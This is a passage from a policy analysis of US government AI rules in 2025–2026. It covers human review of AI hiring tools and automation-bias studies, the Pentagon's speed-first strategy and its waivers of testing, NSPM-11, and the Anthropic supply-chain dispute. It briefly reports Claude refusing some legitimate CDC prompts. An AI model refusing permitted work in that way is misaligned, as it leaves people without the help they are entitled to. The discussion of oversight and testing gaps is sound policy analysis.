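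OPM cannot change Vought's rules. Kupor consulted OMB, but he wrote that Vought's memo prevails if their documents conflict and that agencies remain responsible for their own decisions. He attached a template for notifying the Chief AI Officer, with a "not high-impact" checkbox and space for a "concise explanation". This makes reclassification quicker, although he also asks for the specific facts of the agency's review process. In a model waiver in the same appendix, he asks for compensating controls and a duration, neither of which Vought requires.

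A week later, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (2026) reported that the government would test AI interviews on applicants to Tech Force, a programme that recruits technology experts from private companies for two-year posts. Interviewing is not among Kupor's four uses, but his conditions for scoring would presumably apply if the AI scores the answers.

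### What counts as "a principal basis"

Vought wrote that AI is presumed to be high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for hiring decisions, including "pre-employment screening", and that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Kupor accepted both points. He argued that an official who independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work supplies "the decision's own justification", but that the AI is still a principal basis if the official merely approves its output.

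Deciding that an AI use is not high-impact because a person reviews the output makes sense for simple tools. Suppose a job requires a nursing licence, and an AI tool finds the line in a résumé that mentions one. An official checks the licence and accepts the applicant as qualified. The licence is the basis for the decision, and the tool has done little more than a search function would. Vought's footnote on AI that falls outside the definition supports this reading.

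Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without being subject to the safeguards. His "most striking example" was the evaluation of job applicants, where an AI's summaries and recommendations are likely to influence who is hired. He added that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact, as Kupor had noted in the memo.

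Anex-Ries was concerned with what influences a decision and Kupor with what justifies it, and these can differ. Suppose an AI summary of a résumé leaves out a year of relevant experience. The official reads the summary, checks the résumé for the jobs it mentions, and rejects the applicant for having two years of experience instead of three. The official's reasons cite the résumé, so the decision seems to be based on the record, but the applicant might have qualified if the official had never seen the summary.

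Kupor partly dealt with this problem by requiring that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents. This is a sensible test of influence, but no one can tell from an ordinary case file whether the official passed it. An agency could find out by asking a second official to decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output.

The wording of Vought's memo partly supports Anex-Ries. It refers to "*a* principal basis", so a decision can have more than one, and an official's judgement and an AI's ranking could both qualify. Kupor tends to treat them as alternatives. Human oversight is also one of the seven safeguards for high-impact AI, which would be odd if oversight usually removed a tool from that category. Kupor could reply that the safeguard requires only "suitable" oversight, which may be much less than a full independent review. So his position is defensible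 for tools that find evidence, but weaker for tools that recommend or rank people.

The human review that exempts a tool can also use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and an official normally spends six minutes on each application, or 50 hours in total. The AI writes summaries that take a minute each to read.

| How the official works | Time for 500 applications |
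|---|---|
| Reads each application without AI | 50 hours |
| Reads the summary and then the application as before | 58 hours |
| Uses the AI's references to review each application in three minutes | 25 hours |
| Reads only the summary | 8 hours |

The last method saves the most time, but Kupor would class it as high-impact. The third could meet his conditions if three minutes is enough for a real review. An agency under pressure to hire faster has a reason to move gradually from the third method towards the last, and its paperwork might look the same under both.

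### The same reasoning in agency inventories

Agencies were using this argument before OPM recommended it for hiring. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified tools around the April deadline, and the inventories of the health and homeland security departments contain many more examples. The high-impact label can affect disclosure as well as safeguards, because OMB requires agencies to list each high-impact use separately, even a common commercial use that they could otherwise group with others.

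HHS listed 13 uses that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, and two that it kept in the category. In 2024 it had classed four uses as rights- or safety-impacting. FedScoop found at least three of them still in the 2025 inventory, but none had the high-impact label.

One of the three is a Palantir system for the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for migrant children who arrive without a parent or are separated from one. When border officials separate a family, they send the office a block of text about the parent and the reason for the separation. The AI extracts the details and checks whether anything is missing. HHS said in 2025 that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and was not a principal basis for decisions.

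A year earlier, HHS had classed the tool as safety-impacting, even though its 2024 entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, said that staff would do the final review. Human review therefore doesn't explain the change. The new label may be right if staff reliably check the original text, but a missed detail about a parent could matter a great deal to a separated child.

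The case for a lower label is stronger for another of the office's tools. In 2024 HHS described AI that would process reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care and recommend which reports staff should read first. A similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the office dropped the recommendations, it removed the riskiest part of the tool. But the office was receiving hundreds of these reports a day and blamed its backlog on a shortage of reviewers, so staff may have had little time to check the AI's work.

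HHS also planned to use generative AI to read essays from applicants for health-care scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The tool was not yet in use, and the 2025 inventory did not list it even as presumed high-impact. But scoring applicants is much closer to making a recommendation than extracting a date from a form is. In its 2025 compliance plan, HHS had said it expected to develop "clear metrics" for judging which uses might be high-impact. It did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it had classified these tools.

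The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that the department had presumed to be high-impact but then exempted. For most of the 46, the department argued that the AI only supported a decision, according to FedScoop. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that the department did label 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact.

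One of the exempted tools is ELITE, another Palantir product, which ICE has used since June 2025. It extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records to produce leads for officers who arrest and deport people. The Department of Homeland Security justified the exemption by saying that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs" and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

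An officer who compares the extracted address with the warrant can catch a misreading. But if the officer misses it, police could knock on the door of someone who has nothing to do with the case. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the department's classifications and the lack of identified safeguards "jarring to see".

ICE was more cautious in classifying its own hiring tool. In January 2026 it began using a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to score résumés. It labelled the tool high-impact but had not finished testing it or assessing its impact. FedScoop reported in July that ICE had retired the tool. Under the OPM memo a month later, another agency could class a similar tool as not high-impact if its officials could trace and certify each score.

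Before Vought's memo, Just Security had already criticised Homeland Security for limiting the number of uses that needed safeguards by interpreting "principal basis" narrowly under the 2024 rules.

### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Kupor's argument depends on officials being able to review an AI's output independently. Researchers have long studied *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and criticised them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors have serious consequences, still cites his work. Recent experiments have had more mixed results.

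The study closest to federal hiring comes from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from an AI that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The European Commission reported that participants were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations.

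EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. However, an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice". They did not just approve the AI's recommendations, but they did not filter out the discriminatory ones either. A reviewer who ignores the AI passes Kupor's test of independence, but gains little from the tool and can still make biased decisions.

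Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Similarly, an official who can accept a recommended rejection with one click, but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, would need to do more work to disagree with the AI than to agree. Kupor's requirement to record an independent conclusion helps, because agreeing then takes some work too.

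The evidence is inconsistent on whether reviewers catch fewer errors under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a 2008 experiment in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and a 2022 one in which they relied on it less. A hurried person may accept the AI's answer or not bother to consult it, depending on the task.

Some evidence from recruitment suggests that taking more time helps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches, AI matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Human recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. But the study measured the fairness of the lists, not how often recruiters corrected the AI's mistakes.

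The best evidence for OPM's position comes from the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who often had no knowledge of the task or stake in the result, for example when guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias, and the four that found no bias also used experts. Federal hiring officials have relevant experience and some stake in the outcome, so they may do better than crowd workers. But the professionals in the Commission's experiment also had relevant experience, and it did not make them better at rejecting unfair advice.

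The survey also found that most of the studies showing automation bias involved predictions, which are harder than checking facts. Ranking applicants by how well they would do the job is partly prediction. This is another reason to trust Kupor's argument more for factual eligibility checks, such as confirming that an applicant has a licence, than for rankings.

The quality of the review can make a large difference to applicants. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends rejecting 50 qualified people. Five of them lose their chance at the job if officials catch 90% of these mistakes, and 30 do if officials catch 40%. The files would contain an official's signature in both cases, so the signature alone wouldn't show how good the review was.

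Agencies can measure whether human review works instead of assuming it does. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes one method, counting how often people change a correct initial judgement after seeing wrong advice from the AI. Officials would have to record their own view before seeing the AI's, at least in a sample of cases. Agencies can also recheck rejections at random, but a small sample can miss a high error rate. If an agency rechecks *n* cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 10% after 30 cases and 1% after 300. Under Kupor's template, agencies should revisit a classification if tests or audits show that the review is not working, but the template does not set a sample size.

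Job seekers care a lot about having a person involved. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human made the decision after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. Human involvement mattered more to them than a right to appeal, an opt-out or an audit for bias. This supports OPM's emphasis on human decisions, but they were judging descriptions and could not tell how carefully the person would read their file.

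### Too few staff to review

Careful review also requires enough people. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". He blamed cuts to staff and contract support: "We just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

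Rojas proposed limits on the tools. He would give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as few permissions and as narrow a role as possible. The agency would need a good risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and a buffer zone between its internal systems and outside ones. It would also monitor the tools continuously and follow "zero-trust" principles, which require verifying every request for access, even from inside the network.

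These are sensible precautions for IT security, Rojas's field, because they limit the damage an agent can do if it malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. They would be much less useful for hiring or benefits, because an agent with permission only to read résumés can still misread one. Monitoring might detect an unusual number of rejections, but somebody would have to examine individual cases to find out whether the rejections were wrong.

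Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with Rojas at the same event and wanted to keep humans in the loop. He worried mainly about AI's threat to security and compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". Rojas also favoured more regulation of AI and partly disagreed with what he saw as the administration's wish to give AI companies "free rein".

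Rojas was speaking for himself about IT work, and Will's report does not suggest that Agriculture has removed people from decisions about applicants. But an agency that did remove them could not use OPM's argument, because Kupor would class most AI screening and recommendation tools as high-impact if their output were not independently reviewed. The agency would then need all seven safeguards, including human oversight, or a waiver.

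## The US military's AI-first strategy and its waiver board, 2024 to 2026

Vought's seven safeguards do not cover national security systems, the computer systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive work. The White House sets separate rules for those systems. In October 2024, President Biden used National Security Memorandum 25 to tell national security agencies to adopt AI faster. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required safeguards for others it classed as high-impact.

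President Biden's memorandum on AI assigned the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The testing was voluntary, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. In January of that year, the Department of Defense, which his administration calls the Department of War, had adopted an AI strategy that put speed first far more plainly than any civilian policy had.

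### The January 2026 strategy

In a Department of War (2026) memo issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help commanders with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single accountable leader, and its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months.

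Vought's adoption deadlines for civilian agencies applied only to documents. Hegseth's apply to use, and he attached money to them:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must measure how fast each pace-setting project deploys AI and report the figures monthly.
- Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the first seven.
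- Funding decisions will rest "principally" on how much people use an AI system and how much it helps the mission.
- The Pentagon's head of cost assessment will review the budgets of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI.

In the earlier model of divided effort, these measures raise the reward for adoption but not for safety. The mission-impact measure might detect a tool that fails badly in use, but a tester who stops such a tool before anyone uses it gets no credit under it.

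The 30-day rule is the best-known part of the strategy. Hegseth told the CDAO to agree with AI companies on a delivery schedule "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Read literally, the rule requires the department to be able to update that fast. It does not order every unit to switch to each new model and sets no penalty for being late. But Hegseth also wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", so an officer who kept an older, better-tested model would be going against his clear intention.

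The 30-day rule conflicts with how long approval takes. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to decide that it is secure enough and grant an *authorisation to operate*. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper on how the services buy AI, reports that this routinely takes the Army, Navy and Air Force three to six months or longer. To meet the rule, they would have to cut that time by at least two-thirds.

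Some of that time is duplicated work. If the Air Force has certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers start again and don't have to read the Air Force's evidence. Hegseth ordered "rapid" reciprocity, under which one part of the department accepts another's authorisation. This could save months without removing any safeguard that matters, provided the conditions are similar, but they often are not. The Army makes a separate assessment when software moves from its main network to devices in the field, which may have no connection to that network. A model that works on the main network could fail on those devices.

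### The case for speed

Hegseth's strongest statement on safety is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use *alignment* to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in a memo about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. Either way, he was telling staff to proceed before resolving every doubt.

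Hegseth gave the reasons in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, which Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Hegseth said. He called barriers in areas including testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This is a fair point, because soldiers are in more danger when their unit lacks a useful tool, and a peacetime approval process may not account for that danger.

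The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that China's advantage lies in how quickly its armed forces adopt civilian technology. The Pentagon, by contrast, has usually been able to invent technology but slow to adopt it. The paper's evidence includes a Georgetown University study of 2,857 Chinese military contract awards related to AI in 2023 and 2024, which found a growing number of unconventional suppliers alongside the state-owned companies. The awards show that China's military buys AI widely, but not how well it tests what it buys or how much of it works.

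American forces have also used AI heavily in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. This is strong evidence that commanders find AI useful, but the number of targets does not show how many were correct, which testing is meant to establish.

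Whether delay or error is the greater risk depends on the use. Suppose a new model is worth *b* more per day than the one it would replace, and testing it takes *t* days. Testing has a probability *q* of catching a serious flaw that would otherwise do harm *H*. Then testing is worth the wait if

*q·H > b·t*

With *b* = 1, *t* = 60 and *q* = 4%, the harm would have to exceed 1,500 days' worth of the new model's benefit. A flaw in a tool that drafts emails would rarely do that much harm, but one in a tool that picks targets could. War raises *b*, which is Hegseth's argument, but it can also raise *H*, because more strikes then depend on the same model. And *b* is only the improvement over the previous model, which may be small if that model is only a few months old. Hegseth's statement is therefore plausible for much of GenAI.mil and much less so for Agent Network, but the strategy applies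 it to both.

The strategy's critics also question the view that safeguards are the main cause of delay. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that this view "fundamentally misunderstands" the Pentagon's guardrails, which staff use to protect against catastrophic risks. It puts more weight on reforming procurement. Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal", but they think haste can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has worked out how it fails.

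### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

Hegseth wrote, under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorisations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. This could mean that the department must remove whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of test sites, or that testing is itself a blocker. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which supports the second reading.

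He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive *non-statutory requirements*, which are rules set by the department's own policy rather than by an act of Congress. The board can also escalate other obstacles for "immediate resolution", which according to Lopez means sending them to the deputy secretary. The strategy does not specify the board's members.

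The same under secretary receives the monthly progress reports on the pace-setting projects. The under secretary therefore has a dual mandate much like a civilian Chief AI Officer's, but with far fewer conditions on the power to waive requirements.

| | Chief AI Officer in a civilian agency | Barrier Removal Board |
|---|---|---|
| What it can waive | The safeguards for high-impact AI | Any non-statutory requirement |
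| Grounds | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | None stated |
| Evidence | Written risk assessment of the particular system | None stated |
| Report | To OMB within 30 days, with a public summary | None stated |
| Review | Yearly confirmation | None stated |

The board may have written its own procedures since then, but nothing in the strategy obliges it to.

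One of the main criticisms from Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, was that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, the substitute precautions that usually accompany a waiver (Kirkland, 2026, *Professor*). If the board lets a programme skip a security test, for example, it could require closer monitoring for the first three months. Tillipman called the 30-day pace "extraordinary" for a department that had spent years building a system for testing and assuring AI throughout its life. She expected contractors to be pressed to shorten their schedules, and asked "which testing, documentation and certification baselines survive".

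Normally a programme that wants to skip a test must explain why. Tillipman's wider objection is that under the strategy, which also calls for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI, oversight becomes "something the government must justify adding". This change could affect the government's rights to audit a product and have it tested. Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI without defining it, and Tillipman expects losing bidders to challenge contract awards on that ground.

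The Foreign Policy Research Institute favours the strategy but wants a similar change. It proposes pairing each waiver with continuous evaluation and records that an auditor can check. Otherwise, it warns, the department may build up "hidden compliance debt" that brings a programme down later, when it matters most. The checks would take little of the board's time because they would run after deployment. They would suit software that the department can quickly switch back to an older version, but they could not reverse the effects of a weapon that has already fired.

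### Safeguards in statute

The board cannot waive an act of Congress. Three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law on defence policy, became law with several duties concerning AI. Courtney lists the main ones:

- Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. It has to cover threats such as tampering with a model, leaking its data, and hiding hostile instructions in its input.
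- Section 1513 requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, graded by risk.
- Section 1533 requires a team from across the department, due by June 2026, to write a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use.
- Sections 1534 and 1535 require isolated environments for trying out AI and a steering committee on its future.

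Congress has also created a legal check on waivers for autonomous weapons. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of waivers issued under the department's own directive on these weapons. Because the directive is policy, officials can still waive parts of it, but the board cannot excuse them from giving notice.

Most of these laws require the department to write a policy, form a team or build a facility. They do not require a particular model to pass a particular test before anyone uses it, so they protect less than they seem to. The board could not abolish the assessment framework, but it could probably waive a rule inside it, because the department would have written that rule itself.

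A Pentagon testing manual requires the government to test AI on data that is independent of what the contractor used to train it. A model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. Suppose testers need 60 days to collect fresh data, but the programme wants to deploy the model within 30. The board could waive the rule, since it comes from a manual, and let the programme test on the contractor's data. The file would then contain a completed test with a good score that could be badly misleading.

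### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum for all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, and it organises policy under four pillars:

- *Adoption*: agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay".
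- *Adaptation*: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers, and build their own where that will not do.
- *Assurance*: AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with rigorous testing, and no company may be able to disable or change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
- *Accountability*: agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

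Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for emerging technology, found "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, especially in keeping human commanders responsible. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off.

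The memorandum requires testing but does not say that it must happen before deployment, although Nguyen wrote that, in practice, the standard means a system is "tested before deployment". The memorandum also requires the newest models to arrive without delay. It does not specify which instruction an agency should follow if testing is unfinished when a model comes out.

Trump also weakened the safeguards for a time by rescinding Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" immediately while giving officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. Between June and September, agencies had to rely on existing law and any of their own rules they had kept. Trump asked for the new policy to follow Vought's civilian memo as closely as appropriate, so military and intelligence AI could eventually come under something like the seven safeguards.

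The deadlines that bear most on safety and speed were these.

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director |
| 3 September | Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | The President's science adviser and OMB's director |
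| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Faster buying of the newest models | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence |

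The faster buying process and the testing methods were due on the same day, so agencies could have been ready to bring in new models before they had a common way to test them.

### Two criticisms of the memorandum

The memorandum assigns two specific assurance tasks. Three named officials have to write the assurance strategy, and two of them, with the NSA director acting for the Secretary of War, have to produce the testing methods. Kane and Chaudhry therefore go too far when they object that the memorandum made assurance a pillar without identifying an office responsible for it.

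A narrower version of the criticism is correct. The memorandum does not specify who will run the tests or who can refuse a model that fails. It leaves both decisions to each agency, whose head must also speed up adoption. Biden's civilian testers did not work for a military or intelligence service that was waiting to use the models. The NSA's staff know far more about classified missions and how an enemy might attack a model, which is a good reason to involve them, but their director belongs to the same chain of command that set the 30-day rule. Kane and Chaudhry are also right that the memorandum directs no money to the work. The test range and the research on reliable AI depend on whatever funds Congress provides.

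They also write that the memorandum mandates "the deployment of new models in just a month". The memorandum's wording is "without delay", and the 30-day deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy, which binds only his department. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon therefore has no fixed deadline. Within the Pentagon, the mistake makes little practical difference, because the January rule remained and the new memorandum reinforced it.

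### What happened at the deadlines

The update to the directive on autonomous weapons was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. There is no public sign that the department met the 3 September deadline, although it could have finished a revision without announcing it. Horowitz noted that the Pentagon had been expected to revise the directive anyway, so the order alone is not evidence of looser rules.

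The directive's reach depends on how the update defines an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. If the software falls outside the definition, its developers can avoid the directive without a waiver. This argument over definitions is the military counterpart of the civilian one over "principal basis".

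Outsiders would struggle to check whether the other deadlines were met. White House officials review the testing methods and the assurance strategy before publication, and agencies have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". An agency could have delivered both by 3 October without the public seeing either.

Demonstrations of the pace-setting projects were due by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. If they are right, the mandate failed to speed up adoption as planned, but not necessarily because of safety requirements. Nobody has reported that a project waited for a test. The projects may have been too ambitious for six months, which would fit Kane and Chaudhry's view that the department lacks the staff and infrastructure to adopt AI widely. The strategy also did not require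 public demonstrations, so some may have been private.

No specific waiver from the board appears to be public. Kane and Chaudhry give the board some credit for removing old barriers but do not name a rule it waived or a system that benefited. In April, Courtney criticised the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time after they arise, arguing that the services need a standing way to accept each other's approvals. Outsiders can look for summaries of civilian waivers in an inventory, but they cannot tell how many requirements the board has waived, if any, or whether those included safety tests.

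On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its model. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not expand its capacity to evaluate models to match. If each company released a major model every four months, testers would have 24 to evaluate each year instead of three, and the 30-day deadline would apply to two of them in an average month. The department has also cut its independent testing office.

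### Rules for AI-written software

The clearest safety requirements since the strategy are in "Accelerated Mission Software", a 37-page instruction that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed on 31 August 2026. It took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction tells the department's components to use AI to modernise their software and deliver it faster. It also sets conditions they must meet before the software goes into use.

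Developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. For each AI-enabled capability, the component must identify what could go wrong, confirm before deployment that performance and precautions are good enough, and keep monitoring the capability afterwards. Developers stay "fully accountable" for the result. They may not put non-public code into AI tools that the department has not approved.

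They also have to record which models, versions and important datasets they used, much as a software bill of materials lists the components in a program. If someone later discovers that a model tends to write insecure code, the department can identify which of its programs contain that model's code.

Unlike OPM's hiring memo, Davies's instruction does not let human review replace other safeguards, so the tests still apply.

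Review will probably become the bottleneck. Suppose a change takes ten hours to write and four to check. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, checking takes up four of the remaining five hours. A manager with a target for deployment speed then has little to gain from faster writing, so the pressure shifts to shortening the checks. The instruction forbids skipping them, but the Barrier Removal Board can waive it because it is department policy, not a statute.

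## Supplier limits on government use of AI, 2025 to 2026

The Barrier Removal Board can set aside the Pentagon's own rules, but neither it nor any Chief AI Officer can waive the terms on which a company sells its AI. Those terms often include a *usage policy*, in which customers agree not to use the product for certain purposes. This can work as a safety requirement written by a private company. An agency that dislikes a limit has to negotiate, buy from someone else or force the supplier to drop it. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon tried all three with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

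The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and makes users accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

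This ban was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it through the software or see how the Pentagon used the model, so it might never have learned of a breach.

Even a limit that nobody polices can slow adoption, because staff who respect the contract have to decide whether a planned use counts as mass surveillance and may need to ask the company. Limits built into a model can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Supplier limits also face the democratic objection that they let unelected software executives restrict armed forces commanded by an elected President.

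### From negotiation to ultimatum

For two years the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits as a security problem. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required "any lawful use" terms in every department contract for AI services.

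Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth had made Michael's post responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, so Michael was negotiating over a supplier's limits while also in charge of clearing obstacles inside the department.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a legal label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national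 security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

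Civilian agencies under orders to adopt AI faster had to stop using one of the leading models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the VA suspended it, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons paused work that relied on it. In these cases, the administration's demand for control over the technology, not a safety requirement, overrode the mandate to adopt AI faster.

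### Reliability and the right to decide

Amodei based his case for the limits largely on what Claude could do reliably. In his emails, he said autonomous warfare was beyond Claude's current ability, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed the limits because of its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

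Amodei's argument about surveillance was partly about the law. Anthropic believed that AI allowed surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law offers little protection against such surveillance. But Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main concern was who would make operational decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a four-page memo that became the government's main justification, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the company's offer would have required the department to call it in real time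 for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. A commander could reasonably find such a requirement unacceptable.

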